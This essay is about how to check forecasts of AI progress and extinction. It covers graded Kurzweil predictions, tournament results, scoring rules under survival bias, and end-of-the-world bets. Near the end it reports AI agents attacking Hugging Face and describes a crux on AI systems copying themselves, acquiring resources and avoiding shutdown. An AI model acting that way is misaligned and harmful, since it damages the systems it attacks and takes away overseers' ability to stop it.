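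AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for technologies that might save the predictor's own life, as uploading might. Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing offer some support. He wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, which would let people avoid dying of old age. By 2016 he was giving 2029, according to Luu's *futurist predictions*. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so the predicted date moved from his early sixties to his early eighties. One man's forecasts can't establish a law, but it makes sense to ask how old someone is when they predict uploading or a merger with machines, though a wish to escape death wouldn't explain a forecast that everyone will die by 2036.

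### Five sets of marks for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than those of most futurists because he publishes long lists of dated predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Kurzweil has graded the 2009 predictions for accuracy himself, and volunteers have graded both sets.

| Who marked | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
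|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil gave his own predictions a score of 86% in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Earlier that year, he had divided the same predictions differently and given himself a higher score, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

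Armstrong organised the volunteers because he was dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong reports that eighteen people offered to help and nine did, working through the list in different random orders. He told them to judge the United States as it was in 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. The second group used a separate site, Youtopia, and rated the predictions more harshly.

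Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results for 2019, which were much worse than those for 2009. 24% of the predictions came true, compared with 42% or 30% for 2009. The comparison is approximate because different people marked the 2019 predictions and this time allowed no extra years. Still, both sets come from the same book by Kurzweil, and the predictions for twenty years ahead did worse than those for ten. Several of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality. For example, Kurzweil expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that they could make people think the other person was in the room.

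It's hard to say what a good score would be. Armstrong argues that even 30% is far better than chance, because most specific claims about life ten years ahead turn out false. But some of the predictions were easy, and nobody recorded in 1999 which ones an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. Many also rest on the same assumptions, so one wrong belief about virtual reality makes several predictions wrong.

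Luu scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and gave him only 7% for accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so low scores were normal for the group. The forecasters Luu found more accurate knew one field in depth and learned from their mistakes, but Luu picked them from memory, which probably favoured people with well-known successes.

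These marks don't distinguish a prediction that came true late from one that never will. If Kurzweil's main error is expecting everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the merger he forecast in 2005 for 2045 would arrive in 2085. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. If that is right, his date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his date for the merger, which also requires changes to human bodies.

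### How many computers is a dozen?

Vague wording explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers'. He predicted that by 2009 people would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network, and marked this "essentially correct". He justified the mark by describing someone with a phone, camera, music player or wireless headset in their pockets and a computer and printer on the desk, and noting that each device contains one or more computers.

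Suppose one person has all six devices, each with two processors, and one of the computer's processors has two cores (the parts of a chip that do the calculating). Whether the prediction is true depends on whether the marker counts devices, processors or cores.

| What counts as a computer | Number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Something people would call a computer | 1 | False |
| A device networked with another one on the body | 2 (phone and headset) | False |
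| Any device with a processor | 6 | False |
| Any processor | 12 | True |
| Any processor core | 13 | True |

The person and the gadgets are the same in every row. "Typically" is also ambiguous, because Kurzweil didn't say which people he meant or how many. He could have avoided the argument by predicting that on 31 December 2009 more than half of American adults would carry at least twelve separately sold devices that exchange data with each other. Anyone could have checked that prediction, and it would have been plainly false.

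Kurzweil also counts predictions as "essentially correct" if he thinks they will come true a few years late. As an example, he cites a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass for human in conversation by 2029. If a machine first does so in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that he will lose the money, but he would still call his vision essentially correct, because he believes Kapor expects it to take centuries, if it happens at all. He has a point, since four years is a small error compared with a disagreement of centuries. But the bet will be better evidence than Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, because the two men negotiated detailed rules in advance.

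A prediction that machines will displace humans by 2045 leaves as much room for argument as the dozen computers.

### The tournament's first results

The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided most of these arguments by fixing the wording of their questions beforehand. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including some on AI, energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

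| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made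 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency of experts to expect a lot from their own field.

Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. These results are mildly encouraging for forecasts that extrapolate a measured trend, as the AI Futures Project does with coding, but less useful for forecasts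 of extinction, which has no trend to extend.

In 2026 the institute found signs that the median expert was still underestimating AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, however, collects public predictions about 2025 from the preceding years and finds that most overestimated AI. The post acknowledges a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect a lot of AI. The tournament's participants, by contrast, answered questions that someone else had chosen.

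*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these public predictions, and the AI Futures Project, which created it, has graded it. The group first judged that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August 2026 it had raised this estimate to 70–90%. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. If the whole timeline were stretched to match, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 at 65% of the pace, and in spring 2028 at 90%.

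Grading predictions by pace is more lenient than marking them true or false, since an event that comes a few months late scores nearly full marks. It is also more informative, because it separates a small delay from a complete miss. But the grades cover only the part of the scenario before the first big step, so a scenario could be right about coding speed and wrong about everything that follows.

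### Does being right about 2025 help with 2100?

The best reason to use the short-range record is that forecasts for 2100 include assumptions about the speed of AI progress, and events have now tested some of them. People who were surprised by the results of 2022–2025 had expected slower progress, so they should now expect capable machines sooner. The record also favours the experts over the superforecasters on this point. If the four AI results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the combination about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But they weren't independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models affected several of them. If they count as a single surprise, it favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

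The institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of several risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore don't help a reader choose between the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI and the experts' much higher one. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and all of them covered three years or less, so a longer test with more AI questions might still find a link between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

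Errors about the speed of AI progress also explain only part of the disagreement. Even when participants in the tournament's follow-up assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was a sixth of the AI experts'. The rest of the disagreement is about what would happen after AGI arrived, and scores on mathematics tests are little help in settling that.

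No one has been able to check whether long-range forecasters are well calibrated, that is, whether events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier given a related reason for distrusting experts on this subject. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI usually have to wait decades to find out.

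Some forecasters chose a date such as 2500 because they expected AI to improve slowly, and the recent surprises count against them. The surprises hardly count against forecasters who chose such a date because they expect people to keep control of very capable machines. A forecast of lasting control has also had very little time to be proved wrong, since the three years from 2022 to 2025 are less than 1% of the time from the tournament to 2500.

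More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, which will extend the test to eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts' forecast, since they thought it nine times as likely, but a "no" would do little to show which group forecast better, since the experts gave it 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

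## How can a forecast be tested if nobody would be left to check it?

People can eventually check a forecast about AGI by waiting, but nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of human extinction that came true. People can therefore check extinction forecasts only in worlds where humanity has survived. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only the outcomes that leave them alive.

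### Why 0% gets the best score

Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk compared forecasters who were worried about the risk (the concerned group) with forecasters who thought it very low (the skeptic group). At the end of the study, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptic group's was 0.12%. The table shows how those forecasts would score if the catastrophe were extinction.

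| Forecast | Score if people survive | Score if everyone dies | Average score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.12% | 0.0000014 | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the true chance of extinction is 20%, a forecast of 20% gets the best average score, which is why forecasters normally trust this score. But if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record the scores. Anyone who compared the forecasts in 2101 would see only the scores for survival, where 0.12% beats 20% and 0% beats both. This would be true even if the risk had been 20% and humanity had survived by luck.

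The study's definition of catastrophe also covers a collapse that leaves people alive. But a population below one million, for example, counts only if it stays that low for a million years, so the survivors couldn't check the forecast either.

A harsher scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Good forecasts can make up for the worst possible Brier score, but a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecast could offset. This is a good way to discourage overconfidence about a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population, but after extinction nobody would be left to apply the penalty. If people are still here to score the forecasts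 in 2101, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0% chance would again have a perfect score of 0, while one who gave it 20% would have −0.22.

Extinction questions can also distort a forecaster's overall record. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that people judged by their average Brier score do best to answer only questions that look nearly certain. If a forecaster averages 0.16 on ten ordinary questions, then answers 0% to ten questions about extinction and humanity survives, her average improves to 0.08 although her judgement is no better.

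This incentive may be too remote to matter much. The Metaculus question by jzima, where the combined forecast is 1%, doesn't close until January 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead whether or not the species survives. The selection effect would still bias the results even if every forecaster answered honestly.

Forecasts of disasters that leave plenty of survivors can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, and the institute will be able to check then whether they were right. But a person who is good at forecasting epidemics isn't necessarily good at forecasting extinction.

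### Have all the doomsday dates been wrong?

The historical record could never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. People often dismiss new dates for the end of humanity because all the earlier ones passed without incident, but those failures don't give a success rate in the usual sense. A hundred wrong forecasts out of a hundred would discredit a weather forecaster, because people would have remembered any correct ones.

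Survival is still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a patient knows that her surgeon is either a good one, whose patients survive 99% of the time, or a bad one, whose patients survive 10% of the time. If she wakes up, she should be more confident that she had the good surgeon, because waking up is about ten times as likely with him. This is true even though she couldn't have noticed dying.

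The less likely a forecaster said survival was, the more survival counts against them. Anyone who was certain the world would end in 2000 was wrong, but someone who gave it a 10% chance expected to survive and has lost very little credibility.

Past failures are strong evidence against people who keep announcing dates with great confidence. If someone uses the same method to name five dates in turn, with 80% confidence each time, and the method works, the chance of surviving all five is 1 in 3,125. If all five dates pass without extinction, the method almost certainly doesn't work. If the confidence was only 10% each time, there was a 59% chance that all five would pass, so the same failures are very little evidence against the method. Hinton's "not unreasonable" 10% within ten years is much closer to the second case.

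Past failures also show that people readily predict the end of the world when it isn't coming. Such a prediction is therefore weak evidence by itself, and has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

The argument applies fully to events that leave people alive. If machines had taken over by 2010, or humans had split into two species, people would probably still be around to report it. Failed dates for displacement, transformation and thinking machines are therefore an ordinary track record, and it is fair to count them against the forecasters.

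### What being alive in 2060 would show

If one forecast has a median extinction date of 2050 and another has a median of 2500, and each implies a constant yearly risk, the chance of survival halves every 24 years under the first and every 474 years under the second. Dividing the chance of surviving to a given year under the second forecast by the chance under the first shows how strongly survival to that year supports the second forecast over the first.

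| People still alive in | Chance of this if the median is 2050 | Chance of this if the median is 2500 | Evidence for the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 89% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2040 | 67% | 98% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2060 | 37% | 95% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2100 | 12% | 90% | 7.6 to 1 |
| 2135 | 4% | 85% | 20 to 1 |

If humans survive to 2060, someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely in 2026 should still give the 2050 forecast a 28% chance of being the better guide, although newspapers would probably report that it had failed. Survival would not favour the later forecast by 20 to 1 until about 2135.

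Survival would do even less to settle the 2023 study's disagreement. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the evidence would favour the 0.12% forecast over the 20% forecast by 99.88 to 80, or about 1.25 to 1. Brier scores make the difference look much larger, because the 20% forecast would score 0.04, nearly 28,000 times the 0.0000014 for the 0.12% forecast. Survival would be stronger evidence against Soares's forecast, but it wouldn't refute it. If he meant exactly a 50% chance of extinction by the end of 2036, human survival into 2037 would favour a 1% forecast over his by about two to one.

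Assuming a constant risk also makes this test look stronger than it may be. If the danger begins only when superintelligence exists, surviving until then is no evidence of how dangerous it will be. A forecaster might expect superintelligence in 2030 and give a 20% chance of extinction soon afterwards. If it still hadn't arrived in 2060, anyone could see that the date was wrong, but the 20% estimate would remain untested.

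### Scoring forecasters against each other

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues originally proposed putting skilled forecasters in separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to win is to try to do the same.

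The prize rewards agreement, and people can agree on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer.

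Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if the other forecasters know that someone in the group always works carefully, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. Forecasts of extinction from AI don't meet the second condition. Superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the question in 2022, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of eight.

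The method has done well in a test on short-range questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. Karger and colleagues offered one group prizes for being closest to the truth, offered another prizes for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and entered a third in a random prize draw. People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those who aimed at the truth, and clearly more accurate than those in the draw. They did slightly worse on a second measure, which also took their stated uncertainty into account.

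*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but notes that the experiment was closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on what actually happened. In a forecast of extinction by 2100, both teams would be predicting each other's forecasts, and nobody's prize would depend on the outcome. The experiment's questions also resolved in under four weeks, so the result is limited evidence about a forecast for the end of the century.

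Reciprocal scoring can also penalize a forecaster for knowing more than everyone else. If she has read an important article that the other team missed, she'll score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. This works well for overlooked facts, but it doesn't help someone with an unpopular argument that the other team has read and rejected, even if the argument is right.

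The 2022 tournament gives some reason to worry about this. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk from AI and from every other source of catastrophe and extinction. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. So a good reciprocal score may partly reflect sharing the group's general level of worry, rather than knowing much about any one danger.

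Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call measures of this kind a "silver standard" and think organisers should treat them with caution. They propose asking people for both their own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts, including on questions that will resolve. On those questions, at least, organisers could check whether people who predict others' forecasts well also forecast events well.

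### Bets that pay the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on the end of the world is useless to the pessimist, who would win at the moment when money stopped mattering. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this by having the optimist pay in advance. Caplan (2017) published the terms:

- Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 immediately.
- Yudkowsky pays back $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.
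- The world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.
- If everyone seems to be alive and nobody knows of a takeover, Caplan wins, even if someone argues that an AI system is deceiving them.
- Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI system under their control to end the world, though he would have trouble collecting.

The bet is therefore about extinction, not displacement. Machines could be running every government in 2030 and Yudkowsky would still owe the money.

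It looks as though the odds should reveal a probability, since Yudkowsky accepted $100 for a promise of $200. But the money is due thirteen years later, and people want some return for waiting even when they're sure the world will survive. If that return is r a year after inflation, and p is the chance that the world ends, the bet is fair when:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

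In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same deadline in 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The table gives the probability at which each bet would be fair, assuming a four-year wait for the newer one.

| Yearly return wanted, after inflation | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
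|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

The 2017 bet might imply a probability anywhere from 50% to zero, depending on the interest rate. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030. The newer bet is less sensitive to the interest rate because interest has less time to build up.

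Even these figures apply only to someone choosing between spending $100 now and having $200 later. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation, a bank loan was a better deal than the bet, however sure he was of extinction. Caplan's other investments would also be worthless after extinction, so he could ignore its probability when comparing them with the bet.

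The lender must also consider whether the borrower will pay. At an annual return of 2%, the 2017 terms are fair to someone who sees a 35% chance that the world will end, or to someone who is sure it won't but sees a 35% chance that Yudkowsky will default. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of the world's survival.

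Colbourn's willingness to pay is better evidence of his beliefs. Doubling the money in under four years amounts to a real return of at least 19% a year, far more than most people pay to borrow. He had already made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, with €10,000 at stake and a deadline at the end of 2027. He thought that AGI was up to five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom, while his opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. When the deadlines pass, though, the bets will show only that people survived, which is limited evidence of how large the risk was.

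People can avoid this problem by betting on an outcome that would leave the winners alive to collect. In August 2026, five people agreed the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on whether real US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Ignoring interest, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

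This bet's weakness as a test of extinction forecasts is that people disagree about what such growth would mean for survival. Participants in the 2023 study considered growth of more than 15% in a year before 2070. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 26% if that happened and about 20% if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote one member who would have lowered their estimate if it happened, because humanity would have survived a year with very powerful AI.

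### Questions that resolve early

Growth was one of many possible cruxes in the 2023 study. A crux is a question that resolves soon and whose answer would change someone's long-range forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues rate cruxes by their *value of information*, how much a person can expect the answer to change their forecast, given how likely each answer is.

They illustrate a good crux with someone who gives a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average has to come out at the original figure:

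0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If it came out higher, the person would already have reason to raise the forecast. But the forecast will move one way or the other, by 18.8 points if the event happens and 4.7 if it doesn't. The expected size of the move is:

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = about 7.5 points

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this calculation, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a change from 15% to 18%. They then compare the result with the value of knowing the outcome for certain. The crux in the example has about 5% of that value, and at least half of the concerned group had a question that was roughly this informative for them.

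People with very low forecasts can't expect to change them much. Someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise their forecast to 1% without contradicting themselves, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then be above 0.1%. This limits how much any question can be expected to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

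The best question for doing so was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can do three things: devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". The concerned group's median probability of this was 25%, and the skeptic group's was 1%. A "yes" would raise the skeptic group's median probability of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

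To measure the effect, Rosenberg and colleagues paired each member of one group with each member of the other. In the middle pair, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the METR question could be expected to narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

Most of this narrowing would come from a "no". In that pair, the concerned participant's forecast would fall from 22.9% to 19.4% after a "no" and rise to 30.5% after a "yes". The skeptic's would stay close to 0.2% either way. Discovering that AI systems had these dangerous abilities would therefore widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, even though both forecasts would move in the same direction.

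In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The attack is relevant to what AI systems can do in the wild, and a skeptic who had thought such an attack very unlikely before 2030 has reason to raise their probability of a "yes" to the METR question. But it doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI was still able to shut the agents down, and one incident doesn't establish that AI systems have all three abilities.

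The 5% figure may understate how much people will learn by 2030, because it covers only one question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together. However, participants may have imagined different events when they answered. A worried person might take "yes" to mean an AI system defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless demonstration that barely met the criteria.

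Apart from the longer-range question about growth, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptic group's question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Anyone can check the answers, but these questions share the weakness of reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters and researchers would need some evidence of their own to change their minds, and readers can't tell from the questions what it would be.

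### What makes a dated prediction checkable

A forecaster can make a prediction much easier to check by doing five things:

- Define the event so that a stranger could tell whether it had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study asked whether AI "displacing" humans included people following good advice from AI systems, or gradually turning into machines themselves. The question didn't say.
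- Give a probability as well as a date, and a second probability for an earlier date.
- Set a deadline after which late counts as wrong.
- Name a judge or a source of data, and a replacement in case it disappears. Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed to find another measure of inflation if the official one became unusable. In a bet about AI and the world economy that runs until 2044, described by Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan himself decides what is plausible. That prevents deadlock, but it makes one side the judge.
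- Name an earlier event that people would survive, and say how the forecast will change if it happens and if it doesn't.

Ruth, the hypothetical forecaster who gave 20% by 2100, could state her forecast as a 20% chance that fewer than 5,000 members of *Homo sapiens* will be alive at the start of 2101, and add a 7% chance for the start of 2051. She could also give a 25% chance that the answer to the METR question will be "yes" by the end of 2030, and promise to raise her 20% to 35% if it is and lower it to 15% if it isn't. In January 2031 anyone could score her METR forecast in the ordinary way and check whether she had changed her 20% as promised, but nobody would know yet whether the new figure was right.
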